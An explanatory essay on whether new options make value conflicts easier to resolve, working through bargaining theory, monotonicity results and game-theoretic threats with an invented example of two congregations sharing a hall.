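# Does expanding the option space make value conflicts easier to resolve?

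## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The *option space* of people in a dispute is the set of outcomes they can bring about, together or alone. It grows when someone invents a machine, earns more money or devises a new kind of contract. Economists tend to expect this growth to make disputes easier to settle, because with more options, one side can often gain without the other losing. Some psychologists who study conflict doubt that this holds for a *value conflict*, a dispute in which the parties disagree about what is right or good.

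### Two congregations and one hall

Two invented congregations, Elm Street and Mill Road, both want to rent the same hall on Sunday mornings. A donor lends them a second hall that is just as good, which ends the dispute. Then both buy loudspeakers, and each drowns out the other's sermon. Years later both come into money, and Elm Street builds a bell tower. Mill Road starts building a taller one.

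Each step gave the congregations more options, but of a different kind. The second hall supplied more of what they were fighting over. The loudspeakers gave each congregation a way to make things worse for its neighbour. The money for towers started a contest over who stands higher, which they cannot both win. The claim that more options settle disputes is therefore three claims, one for each kind of option, and they need not all be true.

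Real towns have seen each of these changes. Protestants and Catholics in Gütersloh, in north-west Germany, shared one church from 1655 until 1890, when the Catholics opened their own church nearby. In Jakarta, the amplified call to prayer became common only in the 1960s, once affordable equipment reached the market. Religion Watch's *Pentecostal noise pollution an ecological and social problem in Nigeria* (2025) reports that the researcher Favour Uroko ranks churches as the country's second-largest source of noise pollution, after marketplaces. Rival families in the Tuscan town of San Gimignano had built 72 towers by the late Middle Ages, some as tall as 70 metres. The rivalry eased when the town council forbade anyone to build higher than the tower beside the town hall.

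A height contest in Beirut ended more gently, in a tie, the only result that puts neither side below the other. The new bell tower of Saint George Cathedral is 72 metres high, the same height as the minarets of the neighbouring mosque, as Reuters reported in *Beirut skyline captures religious rivalry and harmony* (2016). The original design was for 75 metres, and the archbishop described the lower height as a sign of solidarity between the faiths.

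### The same story in numbers

Suppose each congregation assigns a value of 10 to a morning service in a hall, 6 to an afternoon service, and 2 to a meeting in members' living rooms. These numbers are arbitrary. Each pair below lists Elm Street's payoff first.

With one hall, Elm Street could take the mornings and Mill Road the afternoons, for (10, 6), or they could swap, for (6, 10). Alternating between these week by week gives an average of (8, 8). They could also waste the mornings by leaving the hall empty and taking turns in the afternoon, for (4, 4). In bargaining theory, the *feasible set* contains every combination of payoffs that some agreement would give the parties, so it includes all four of these pairs. The *disagreement point* is the payoff each party gets if they reach no agreement. If the hall's owner would then rent to neither, both are left with their living rooms, and the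 disagreement point is (2, 2).

A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from (4, 4) to (8, 8) is a Pareto improvement, but moving from (8, 8) to (10, 6) is not, because Mill Road drops from 8 to 6. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of agreements from which no party can gain unless another loses. With one hall, the frontier is a straight line from (10, 6) to (6, 10), and the congregations' interests conflict along it.

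The second hall moves them to (10, 10), a Pareto improvement on every point of the old frontier. The new frontier is that single point, so they have nothing left to bargain over.

An *externality* is an effect of one party's action on another who did not agree to it. Suppose a congregation gains 1 by broadcasting its service, because passers-by hear it, and its neighbours lose 3. If Elm Street alone broadcasts, the result is (11, 7). Each congregation is better off by 1 with its speakers on, whatever the other does, so both switch them on and end at (8, 8), the same result as when they took turns in one hall.

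A *positional good* is one whose worth depends on having more or better than others. Suppose two people each start with a payoff of 10 and can build a tower. Building lowers the builder's payoff by 1. Whoever stands taller gains 2, and the other person loses 2. If only one builds, the payoffs are (11, 8) or (8, 11), depending on who builds. If both build to the same height, each loses 1 and gains nothing, which leaves them at (9, 9).

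| What the congregations have | Without an agreement | With an agreement to take turns or hold back |
|---|---|---|
| One hall | (2, 2) | (8, 8) |
| Two halls | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Two halls and loudspeakers | (8, 8) | (10, 10) |
| Two halls and money for towers | (9, 9) | (10, 10) |

New options never hurt in the right-hand column. The congregations can always agree to leave the speakers off or the towers unbuilt, so an added option cannot make their best agreement worse. New options do harm only in the middle column, which applies to people who cannot reach or keep an agreement.

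Conflicts over noise and rank also differ in that further options can resolve only the first. Soundproof walls would let both congregations broadcast without disturbing each other, but however many bricks they have, they can't both have the taller tower.

### Values and resources

So far the congregations have had a *resource conflict*, a dispute over who gets how much of something both sides want. Leiden University's description of a research project on the subject gives time and money as typical resources, and justice and religion as typical sources of value conflict. The distinction dates back at least to 1963, when the Norwegian sociologist Vilhelm Aubert separated two types of conflict in *Competition and dissensus*.

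A second hall settles only the conflict over resources. If Elm Street's real complaint is that Mill Road preaches heresy, the second hall may make the conflict worse, because it gives Mill Road a better place to preach.

Outsiders can easily mistake one kind of dispute for the other. In *Between a rock and a hard place*, a thesis on mediation, Illes (2021) describes a man who complained about loud noise late at night from the married couple next door. Once a mediator had them talking, it became clear that the man was in effect reporting domestic violence. He wanted justice for the wife, who preferred that he stay out of it, and the husband had no interest in mediation. Thicker walls would have solved the noise problem but not addressed the man's actual grievance.

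Many real disputes are about both resources and values. People who argue about money often also disagree about the right way to share it. Illes, following earlier researchers, places disputes on a continuum from pure resource conflict to pure value conflict. Druckman and Zechmeister, in *Conflict of interest and value dissensus* (1973, reprinted 2023), proposed that a conflict over a scarce resource grows more intense when the parties derive their positions from a clash of values. *Nature conservation versus climate protection* (2023) similarly argues that opposed goals are basically negotiable as long as the underlying values don't conflict.

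Some evidence supports a more hopeful reading, that fewer disputes are mainly about values than the parties suppose. Schuster, Harinck and Trötschel (2022), in *Activating an integrative mindset improves the subjective outcomes of value-driven conflicts*, point out that two parties may argue from compatible values. Tradition and sustainability are compatible, for example, yet people who rank them differently can fight bitterly over how to develop part of a city. *Conflict in intensive care units* (2026) gives the example of a family that demands that doctors do "everything". The family may above all want to know that nobody will abandon the patient, which a hospital can often promise whatever the treatment. The paper also suggests that many so-called values conflicts are clashes over more superficial norms and expectations, though it concedes that there is less evidence for this part of its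 framework.

### Expand or fight

The economist Robin Hanson stated the optimistic thesis most simply in *Expand vs Fight in Social Justice, Fertility, Bioconservatism, & AI Risk*, a 2019 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He draws a graph whose horizontal axis shows how much you, or your group, get of what you want, and whose vertical axis shows how much others get of what they want. A shaded region contains every possible outcome, its outer edge is the frontier, and a dot marks the status quo. You can try to get more by moving along the frontier, which leaves others with less. Hanson calls this fighting. You can also push the frontier outward, which he calls expanding, and he expects this to help both you and them. He wants social norms that praise expansion and treat fighting as suspect until someone justifies it.

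Hanson does not think every new activity expands anything. Economists use the term *rent-seeking* for efforts to gain a larger share of a total that also shrink it, and a race to build towers looks much like that. He also makes an exception for market failures, where free choice and trade leave possible gains unrealised. His example is a person who experiments with nuclear weapons in a basement near a crowded city. The loudspeakers are a milder example. Where nobody can point to such a failure, he regards the wish to control other people's choices as an urge to fight. He includes choices about how they raise their children, alter their bodies and manage their AI systems.

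The graph leaves two questions open. The first is where the dot will move. When the frontier moves outward, some points on it are better for everybody, but others are much better for one side and worse than before for the other. Economists often call a change efficient if the winners *could* compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they pay anything. By that standard, a society can expand its possibilities while some of its members lose. Where the parties end up depends on their *bargaining rule* (the formula that picks one agreement from the feasible set) and on what each can do alone.

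The other question is what the axes should measure. Some people care directly about how others live, which Hanson calls having "meddling preferences". He sets these preferences aside because he thinks the evidence for them is often weak and they do not usually change the frontier. This is a large omission for value conflicts. Compared with taking turns, the second hall gives Elm Street 2 more. But if Elm Street minds Mill Road's growing influence by more than 2, the hall makes Elm Street worse off by its own standards, and the gift is no longer a Pareto improvement. Saying that Elm Street ought not to mind is a moral judgement about which wants should count, and it takes a side in the dispute.

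The sceptical thesis is that new options mostly give people new ways to harm, threaten and outrank one another, and do nothing to resolve disagreements about right and wrong. The psychologist Carsten de Dreu makes the second claim in an interview with Social Science Bites (2023). He says that groups fight over resources and over ideas. Fights over resources can end in negotiation, but in conflicts over truth "there is no middle ground, no trade-off."

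Even if De Dreu is right about the ideas themselves, the optimist may still be right about resolving conflicts. One of the mediators Illes interviewed agreed that people will not bargain away part of a value and that asking them to do so backfires, but advised looking for solutions within the situation that leave space for both values. A larger option space ought to contain more of these solutions. The engineer Eric Drexler's scenario of a thousandfold expansion in what humanity can make is the extreme version of this hope.

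### Having an option and using it

A deal that would leave everyone better off helps only if the parties notice it. Suppose Elm Street cares most about starting early, and Mill Road cares most about having the kitchen at lunchtime. Both have asked for "Sunday morning", so they may well split the Sundays between them without learning that an early slot and a late slot would suit them both every week. *The Bamberg Trucking Game*, a paper on how people detect win–win solutions, describes a *fixed-pie bias*, in which negotiators assume that every gain for one side is a loss for the other, so they settle for a compromise without looking for such deals. But when interests are directly opposed, compromise is the best both can do, according to *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability*. A trade can leave both parties better off than meeting halfway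 only when they have different priorities.

Negotiators may notice the deal and still be unwilling to sign it. Schuster and colleagues treat this as a separate difficulty in disputes that touch on values. Negotiators must make concessions without feeling like sell-outs, and then stand behind an agreement with someone who seems to live by different principles. A congregation that believes its neighbours are leading souls astray may see that the early slot suits it and still refuse to sign an agreement with them.

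Someone then has to enforce the agreement. If both congregations promise to leave their loudspeakers off, each still gains 1 by breaking the promise. Ellemers and Scheepers (2025), in *Intergroup relations*, count institutions that formalise norms and regulate their enforcement among the general preconditions of social development. In San Gimignano, the council capped the towers. After a complaint about noise from a temple and a mosque in Delhi, the High Court limited the use of amplification by houses of worship (Religion Clause, *Indian Court Limits Use of Loudspeakers By Houses of Worship*, 2012). New technology can expand what people are able to do to each other much faster than anyone builds institutions like these.

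### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal theory derives the consequences of stated assumptions. For instance, it can prove that under a particular bargaining rule, a party may lose when the set of feasible options grows. Such proofs don't show how strongly the residents of Elm Street object to heresy.

In an experiment, researchers can vary one feature of a dispute, hold the rest steady, and attribute a difference in results to that feature. In Harinck and Druckman's *Do Negotiation Interventions Matter?* (2017), for example, 127 pairs of people negotiated over a conflict of either resources or values, with different kinds of help or none. But experiments are artificial. The 253 participants in the study by Schuster and colleagues bargained online with a simulated counterpart and did not have to live alongside the other side afterwards.

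Surveys reach many more people than laboratory experiments, and researchers can use them to ask about choices they couldn't stage in a laboratory, such as whether to accept a lower income in a society where everyone else has even less. But respondents don't gain or lose money by their answers, and they may choose differently when the money is real.

Field studies observe conflicts with real stakes and grievances, but several possible causes change at once, so their effects are hard to separate. A town that grows rich, for example, also gets new residents, schools and politicians. Interviews with practitioners are limited by their reliance on recollection, as when Illes spoke to 19 Dutch mediators about their own cases.

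Field experiments try to combine control with real-life conditions, and the best-known one on conflict between groups is directly relevant to adding options. Between 1949 and 1954, Muzafer Sherif, Carolyn Wood Sherif and their team ran three summer camps where they split boys of 11 and 12 into groups and made them compete. Ellemers and Scheepers report that when the researchers then tried to make peace, shared treats such as films and fireworks only gave the boys new occasions for hostility. Relations improved when the groups faced a common opponent or a task that needed both of them, such as repairing the camp's water supply or hauling a food truck up a hill. This would suggest that the kind of option matters more than the number, but the camps are weak evidence for it. The staff photographed acts of aggression that they could have stopped, which may have made the conflict worse, and one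 of the three studies ended early because the boys realised that the adults were manipulating them.

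## Bargaining theory: who gains when the feasible set grows

Bargaining theorists use rules to work out where the two sides in Hanson's graph end up when the frontier moves outward. John Nash founded the field in 1950. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what negotiators will do or as a recommendation that an arbitrator might make. Under two of the three rules that dominate the literature, a party can lose because the feasible set has grown.

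### Three bargaining rules

The standard theory assumes that the feasible set is bounded and includes its edge, that some agreement is better for everyone than disagreement, and that parties can throw payoff away. It also assumes that they can agree to a lottery between any two agreements and value it at its average payoff. Kıbrıs gives the example of a couple who toss a coin between the park and the cinema. Rachmilevitch (2012) notes in *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* that people may consider some issues too important to gamble on. Lotteries are therefore less plausible in a value conflict, such as a congregation's dispute over doctrine.

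The *Nash rule* picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. When Elm Street and Mill Road had one hall, their disagreement point was (2, 2) and their frontier ran from (10, 6) to (6, 10). The Nash rule picks (8, 8), where the product is 6 × 6 = 36, compared with 8 × 4 = 32 at (10, 6).

Nash proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

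- Pareto optimality: the chosen agreement lies on the Pareto frontier.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from every party's side, all parties get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: multiplying one party's payoff numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, does not change the actual agreement.
- Contraction independence: if the feasible set shrinks but still contains the chosen agreement, the rule picks that agreement again.

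The *Kalai–Smorodinsky rule* starts from the most that each party could gain in any agreement that leaves nobody worse off than disagreement. It gives every party the same fraction of its own maximum gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Each congregation could gain at most 8 from the single hall, by rising from 2 to 10. At (8, 8) each gains 6, three quarters of its maximum, so this rule selects the same outcome as Nash's.

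Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that only one rule for two parties satisfies a set of four axioms. They kept Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced contraction independence with *individual monotonicity*. Under this axiom, if the feasible set grows and one party's best attainable payoff stays the same, the other party must not lose. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extended and modified the rule for any number of parties.

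The *egalitarian rule* gives every party the same gain, as large as the feasible set allows. With one hall, it also picks (8, 8). Ehud Kalai showed in 1977 that it is the only rule that satisfies another four axioms, a theorem Kıbrıs presents for two parties. The first axiom is symmetry. The second is a weak form of Pareto optimality, which forbids only agreements that *every* party could improve on. The third is translation invariance, under which adding a constant to a party's payoffs makes no difference, though multiplying them may. The fourth is *strong monotonicity*, under which no party loses when the feasible set grows.

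### The renovation and the television offer

The three rules give the same result for the hall because the problem is symmetric. Their results differ in two examples where the feasible set grows more on one side than on the other. Both examples keep the disagreement point at (0, 0), although new technology can move that point too.

Suppose the congregations share a cramped building. The feasible set has corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.75, 0.75) and (0, 1), with Elm Street's payoff first, and all three rules give (0.75, 0.75). A renovation expands the set, replacing the corner at (0.75, 0.75) with one at (1, 0.7). For any positive payoff that Elm Street could already get, Mill Road's maximum payoff is now higher.

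The Nash rule now picks (1, 0.7), where the product of the payoffs is 0.7. Mill Road's payoff drops from 0.75 to 0.7. The other two rules pick the point on the new frontier where both payoffs are equal, at about 0.77 each.

Mill Road loses because it now gives up less for each unit Elm Street gains. In the cramped building, Mill Road would have given up 3 units for each unit Elm Street gained beyond 0.75. After the renovation, it gives up only 0.3. Moving from (0.77, 0.77) to (1, 0.7) raises Elm Street's payoff by 30 per cent and lowers Mill Road's by 9 per cent, so the product of their payoffs rises.

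Kalai and Smorodinsky raised this objection to Nash's rule. As Rachmilevitch (2010) summarises it in *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, the Nash rule may give one party less even when the most that party can get rises for every payoff of the other. Both congregations' best attainable payoffs are 1 before and after the renovation. The Nash rule therefore fails even *restricted monotonicity*, a weaker requirement that neither party lose when the feasible set grows without changing those best payoffs.

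The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can leave one side worse off when new options do change the best payoffs. Suppose the congregations start with the unit square, with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). Both can have everything they want at (1, 1), so every rule picks that point. Then a broadcaster offers Elm Street a contract that requires sole use of the building. This adds the point (2, 0), along with every mixture of the contract and the old arrangements.

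Elm Street can now gain at most 2. At (1, 1) it would get half of its maximum while Mill Road gets all of its own, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule moves to (4/3, 2/3), where each gets two thirds of its maximum. Mill Road loses a third of its payoff because Elm Street's maximum has risen. The Nash and egalitarian rules stay at (1, 1).

| Feasible set | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
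| Cramped building | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| After the renovation | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) | (0.77, 0.77) |
| Unit square | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After the television offer | (1, 1) | (4/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |

When the feasible set grows, the old agreement is still available, and in the case of the renovated building, some new agreements are better for both congregations. But a bargaining rule may lead to an outcome that is neither the old agreement nor a Pareto improvement on it. Whether more options make a value conflict easier to resolve therefore depends on how people choose among them, as well as on how many there are.

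### Why equal gains protect everyone

The egalitarian rule moves from the disagreement point along the line of equal gains until it reaches the edge of the feasible set. Thomson (2007) explains in *Fair Allocation Rules* that no party can lose when the set expands, because the parties can move further up the same line.

The line need not give equal gains. A *proportional rule* fixes some other ratio, such as two units for Elm Street to every one for Mill Road, and picks the furthest feasible point along that line. Kalai's 1977 paper characterised this family, and every member is monotonic for the same reason. This depends on the parties fixing the ratio in advance. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also follows a line, but a television offer changes the line's slope.

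Kalai connected monotonicity with negotiating in steps. Suppose the parties first settle a small problem and then treat the result as their disagreement point when more options become available. Under a proportional rule, they reach the same agreement as if they had considered all the options at once. Any rule with this property must be monotonic if it never gives a party less than the disagreement payoff, because each party then gets at least as much from the new agreement as from the old one.

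A monotonic rule can still be unfair. Kıbrıs points out that a dictatorial rule, which gives one party as much as possible and leaves everyone else at the disagreement payoff, is also strongly monotonic. The others never lose when the feasible set grows because they get the disagreement payoff either way. The symmetry axiom rules out dictatorial rules.

### Better technology

Strong monotonicity is a severe requirement because it applies however the set of possible payoffs grows. Chen and Maskin (1999), in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments*, describe a case in which one party's technology improves, the other's deteriorates, and the set still expands. Strong monotonicity requires that even the party whose technology deteriorated not lose. Chen and Maskin replace it with *technological monotonicity*, which requires that neither party lose, but only when neither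 party's technology has deteriorated.

In Chen and Maskin's model, two parties divide a fixed stock of inputs, and each turns its share into output on its own. More inputs never reduce a party's payoff. A party with no inputs gets zero, a party with all of them gets something positive, and disagreement leaves both with nothing. The parties can use lotteries, and the Pareto frontier slopes strictly downwards. Chen and Maskin prove that only the egalitarian rule satisfies Pareto efficiency, technological monotonicity and a weak form of symmetry, which requires equal payoffs only when the parties have identical payoff functions.

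The theorem excludes the most familiar compromise, a fifty–fifty split. Suppose the congregations divide an orchard, and each one's harvest, as a fraction of the full harvest, is the square of its share of the land. An equal split gives each a quarter of the full harvest. If they toss a coin for the whole orchard, each can expect half on average. The equal split is wasteful because larger plots yield more per acre.

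An obvious repair is to start from the equal split and divide any further gains equally. In the orchard, this gives both congregations 1/2. Suppose Elm Street then buys machinery that makes its harvest equal to its share of the land, which raises its harvest from any plot smaller than the full orchard. Half the land now yields 1/2 for Elm Street and 1/4 for Mill Road. The largest possible total is still 1, so they divide the remaining 1/4 equally. Elm Street's purchase therefore raises its own outcome to 5/8 and reduces Mill Road's from 1/2 to 3/8.

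Mill Road would therefore gain by wrecking the machine. Chen and Maskin give this as a practical reason for technological monotonicity, since the axiom may be needed to remove the motive for sabotage where parties can damage each other's production. The egalitarian rule leaves both at 1/2 before and after the purchase, so Mill Road has no motive to wreck the machine, but Elm Street has no reason to buy it.

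The theorem has limits. When the parties divide a single good and large shares have no advantage of this kind, the fifty-fifty split satisfies all three axioms. Chen and Maskin also do not settle whether their result holds for more than two parties.

### More goods to divide

A similar difficulty arises when technology stays the same and the parties receive more goods. *Resource monotonicity* requires that nobody lose when there is more to divide. Moulin and Thomson (1988), in *Can everyone benefit from growth?*, prove that no method of division can combine this requirement with Pareto optimality and a guarantee that everyone does at least as well as under an equal split.

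For example, two congregations, Elm Street and Mill Road, are baking cakes for a sale. Each Elm Street cake takes one bag of flour and two of sugar, and each Mill Road cake takes two of flour and one of sugar. If they share 12 bags of each ingredient, each congregation can bake four cakes.

A donor then adds 12 bags of sugar. An equal split would give each congregation 6 bags of flour and 12 of sugar, enough for six Elm Street cakes or three Mill Road cakes. Baking that many of each uses all the flour, so (6, 3) is the only outcome that meets the guarantee. If the donor adds 12 bags of flour instead, the only such outcome is (3, 6).

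If nobody loses from either gift, Mill Road and Elm Street must each have started with at most three cakes. But they could have baked four each, so the starting point was inefficient. No method can therefore meet all three requirements.

Thomson states the formal theorem for divisible goods and people who like mixtures, always want more of everything, and keep the same tastes as they grow richer. My-recipe-or-nothing preferences like those at the bake sale are a limiting case, which the proofs approach as closely as necessary. The contradiction remains even if each person is promised only the value of some tiny fixed percentage of the total.

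The egalitarian rule avoids this problem by dropping the guarantee. It keeps the congregations at four cakes each and leaves the extra sugar unused. Mill Road loses nothing, but Elm Street can fairly complain that it could have baked six under an equal split. Thomson bases the case for monotonicity on solidarity, the principle that when nobody is responsible for a change, everyone's welfare should move in the same direction. That is a reasonable ideal, though Elm Street's complaint shows its drawback.

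The clash depends on what people want. Alkan (1994), in *Monotonicity and envyfree assignments*, notes that the demonstration concerns divisible goods that complement each other, as flour and sugar do. Thomson reports that a market that starts from equal shares is resource-monotonic when goods are close enough substitutes and people want more of each as they get richer. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2016), in *Competitive Fair Division under additive utilities*, defend this market rule against the egalitarian one when the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its parts, and resource monotonicity is among the properties they consider. Growth is thus most likely to divide people when it supplies much more of one good but no more of the goods they need to use with it.

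### Two parties and three

Rachmilevitch (2019), in *Egalitarianism, utilitarianism, and the Nash bargaining solution*, proves that when the feasible set grows for two parties under the Nash rule, if either the lower payoff or the total falls, the other always rises. The renovation, for example, cut the lower payoff from 0.75 to 0.7 but raised the total from 1.5 to 1.7.

The result holds for every two-party rule that maximises a symmetric, strictly concave, non-decreasing function of the payoffs. Strict concavity means, roughly, that the function is higher for balanced payoffs than for unequal ones with the same total. The result also assumes that the disagreement point is zero, that the feasible sets are convex, and that either a single agreement gives the largest total or the parties are dividing a fixed sum.

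The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does not belong to this group. If the television contract is worth 1.9 to Elm Street instead of 2, the rule's outcome moves from (1, 1) to about (1.29, 0.68). The lower payoff falls, and the total falls from 2 to 1.97, so the outcome is worse both for someone who cares about the worst-off and for someone who cares about the sum.

With three or more parties, as in many value conflicts, every rule in Rachmilevitch's group fails in this way for some pair of sets. Suppose a third congregation, Station Road, joins Elm Street and Mill Road. Their best available agreement is (7, 2.2, 2.2), and no other agreement gives any of them more. They then discover new arrangements that allow any payoffs for which Elm Street's, plus twice Mill Road's, plus three times Station Road's, comes to at most 18. The Nash rule picks (6, 3, 2). Mill Road gains 0.8, but the total falls from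 11.4 to 11 and the lowest payoff from 2.2 to 2. Elm Street and Station Road both lose, although the old agreement is still available.

### Can we compare the parties' gains?

The egalitarian rule may protect everyone, but "equal gains" has a meaning only if the parties' payoffs can be measured on the same scale. Kıbrıs illustrates the problem with a negotiation between the European Union and a country that wants to join. They bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If the country's payoff equals the tariff and the Union's equals 1 minus the tariff, all three rules set the tariff at 1/2.

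Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoff doesn't change its preferences, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules still set the tariff at 1/2. But the egalitarian rule raises the tariff to 2/3, because the Union now appears to gain twice as much from each concession.

No symmetric alternative avoids this problem. Scale invariance includes translation invariance, so by Kalai's theorem any scale-invariant rule that was also symmetric, weakly Pareto optimal and strongly monotonic would have to be the egalitarian rule, which is not scale-invariant. A rule that guarantees growth never hurts a party must compare gains between parties or treat them asymmetrically.

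Chen and Maskin reply that we can compare the parties' gains without judging who is happier. If each party can imagine its best possible outcome under any technology, we can assign that outcome a payoff of 1 for each party and use the resulting scales to equalise gains.

This works only if the scales stay fixed. If Elm Street resets its scale each time its prospects improve, the result is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the television offer again leaves Mill Road worse off. In value conflicts, equalising gains as fractions of each side's ideal also favours whichever side has, or claims to have, the greater ambition. A congregation that wants to convert the whole town will count an extra morning in the hall as a tiny fraction of its ideal, while a neighbour that wants only a quiet service will count the same morning as a large fraction.

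### Can the loser refuse?

The renovation can leave Mill Road worse off even though an agreement needs its consent. If Mill Road refuses, it gets its disagreement payoff of 0, which is much worse than 0.7, because refusing does not bring back the old agreement.

A well-known model of haggling supports this reply. Two parties take turns making offers, and either can refuse as often as it likes. Kıbrıs reports a 1986 result by Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky that the outcome approaches the one the Nash rule picks as the parties become more patient. A party in this model can still lose when the feasible set grows, even though it can refuse every offer.

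A binding lease would protect Mill Road better. If the lease gives the congregations (0.75, 0.75), it becomes their disagreement point when they bargain over the renovated building. The Nash rule then gives them about (0.79, 0.76), so both gain. Elm Street would rather cancel the lease and start again, since that would give it 1. The congregations may therefore quarrel over whether the lease still binds them before they discuss the new rooms.

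Without a lease, Mill Road's best defence may be to block the renovation, if it can. Then neither congregation gets the 0.77 that both could have had. If Elm Street could be trusted to keep a promise to divide the gains in a fixed ratio, Mill Road would have no reason to object.

Fixed ratios also help parties who do not yet know whether the renovation will go ahead. They might want an interim contract in case talks collapse while they wait, but each may fear that signing one will weaken its position later. Rachmilevitch's paper on gradual negotiations shows that under a proportional rule, they can always find an interim contract that is better for everyone than disagreement and does not change the final agreement, whether or not the feasible set grows. Under a few mild conditions, only proportional rules have this property. The proof covers any number of parties and does not require them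 to accept lotteries.

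## Game theory: new options as threats, temptations and harms to others

The renovation and the television offer changed what Elm Street and Mill Road could achieve together, but both would still get nothing if they failed to agree. Many real inventions also change what happens without an agreement. They may improve what one party can get on its own or let it damage the other's prospects, and either change affects the deal the two sides reach.

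### Better alternatives and new threats

Suppose the congregations jointly own a hall that they let to tenants on weekdays, and neither can sign a lease without the other. The rent is P, and they can divide it however they like. Without an agreement, Elm Street gets dA and Mill Road gets dB. An agreement therefore adds P − dA − dB to what they would otherwise have. The Nash rule splits this surplus equally, because two gains with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Mill Road's payoff is

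dB + (P − dA − dB)/2 = (P + dB − dA)/2.

Mill Road therefore gains from a change only if the rise in P exceeds the rise in dA minus the rise in dB.

At first the hall's rent is 1 and both would get 0 without an agreement, so each gets 0.5. A new roof then raises the rent to 1.2, but Mill Road's payoff also depends on what else has changed. A school that wants to rent the hall might tell Elm Street that it will pay 0.6 for Elm Street's garden if it can't have the hall. Or Elm Street might buy loudspeakers and threaten to drown out Mill Road's services if there is no deal, and the noise would lower Mill Road's payoff by 0.4.

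| Situation | Rent | Without agreement (Elm Street, Mill Road) | With agreement (Elm Street, Mill Road) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old roof | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| New roof | 1.2 | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| New roof, school's offer to Elm Street | 1.2 | (0.6, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) |
| New roof, loudspeakers for Elm Street | 1.2 | (0, −0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) |
| New roof, loudspeakers for both | 1.2 | (−0.4, −0.4) | (0.6, 0.6) |

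The school's offer and Elm Street's loudspeakers each leave Mill Road with less than it had under the old roof, even though there is more rent to share. The egalitarian rule would not protect Mill Road, because it also gives the payoffs shown in every row. Strong monotonicity protects a party only if the disagreement point does not change.

Elm Street's loudspeakers change the division of the rent even if they are never switched on, because Elm Street would use them if the talks failed. A threat can help the party making it even when carrying it out would hurt both sides. If broadcasting would also leave Elm Street 0.1 worse off, it would still get 0.75 from the agreement, compared with 0.6 if it had no loudspeakers. By the formula, a threat helps the party making it whenever carrying it out would hurt the target more than it would hurt that party. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to let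 each party choose its threat before bargaining. In a value conflict, a party can threaten to do whatever the other finds abhorrent, and carrying out such threats might require little sacrifice in a very rich future.

When both congregations have loudspeakers, they go back to equal shares, but each now loses 0.4 if the talks break down. The Nash rule does not account for this danger because it assumes that they always reach an agreement.

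### A temptation that hurts both sides

An extra option can also leave everyone worse off without a threat, as happened when both congregations broadcast their services to passers-by. Suppose two players can only cooperate, and each gets 3. Then each gains the option to betray the other. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. If both betray, each gets 1.

Each player gets a higher payoff by betraying, whatever the other player does. Betrayal yields 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a traitor. Both players therefore betray, and their payoffs fall from (3, 3) to (1, 1), an outcome known as the *prisoner's dilemma*. Both would be better off without the new option to betray.

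They would also gain from the option of an enforceable contract to cooperate. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, describes a version that needs no court. An AI system that could prove how it will behave might promise to cooperate if and only if the other system has committed to the same rule.

But the power to make binding promises can also cause conflict. In another of the group's examples, two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a resource, and each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either discovers the clash. Each could promise to back down if the demands clash, but might fear that the other would exploit that promise by demanding more.

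### Options that other people condemn

Some people lose from a new option simply because somebody else uses it. The economist Amartya Sen gave the classic account of this problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He wrote that if you prefer pink walls to white ones, society should let you have them, even if most of the community would like your walls white. He proved that even a tiny amount of this freedom can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, society should too.

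Sen's example involves two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to have to read it, and would rather read it than see it go to waste. The contradiction takes four steps:

- Lewd should be free to choose what Lewd reads, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it".
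- Prude should have the same freedom, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
- It follows that "Lewd reads it" ranks above "Prude reads it".
- But both of them prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so by the Pareto principle the ranking should be the other way round.

The general theorem is that no rule for turning people's preferences into a social choice can work for every possible set of preferences, obey the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over at least one choice each.

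The example also shows why a new option may fail to be a Pareto improvement. Before the book arrives, nobody can read it, which is Prude's favourite outcome. If both are then free to choose whether to read it, Lewd does, which is Prude's least favourite outcome. This makes Lewd better off and Prude worse off, even though nobody has taken anything from Prude or forced Prude to do anything. The same thing happens whenever a party condemns what a new technology allows others to do.

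A contract might help here too. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to letting Lewd read it. In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed a weaker version of individual rights that allows such contracts and is consistent with the Pareto principle. But the contract is hard to enforce, because once Lewd has given up the book, Prude would rather leave it unread. Even if Prude keeps the promise, Prude is worse off than before the book arrived.

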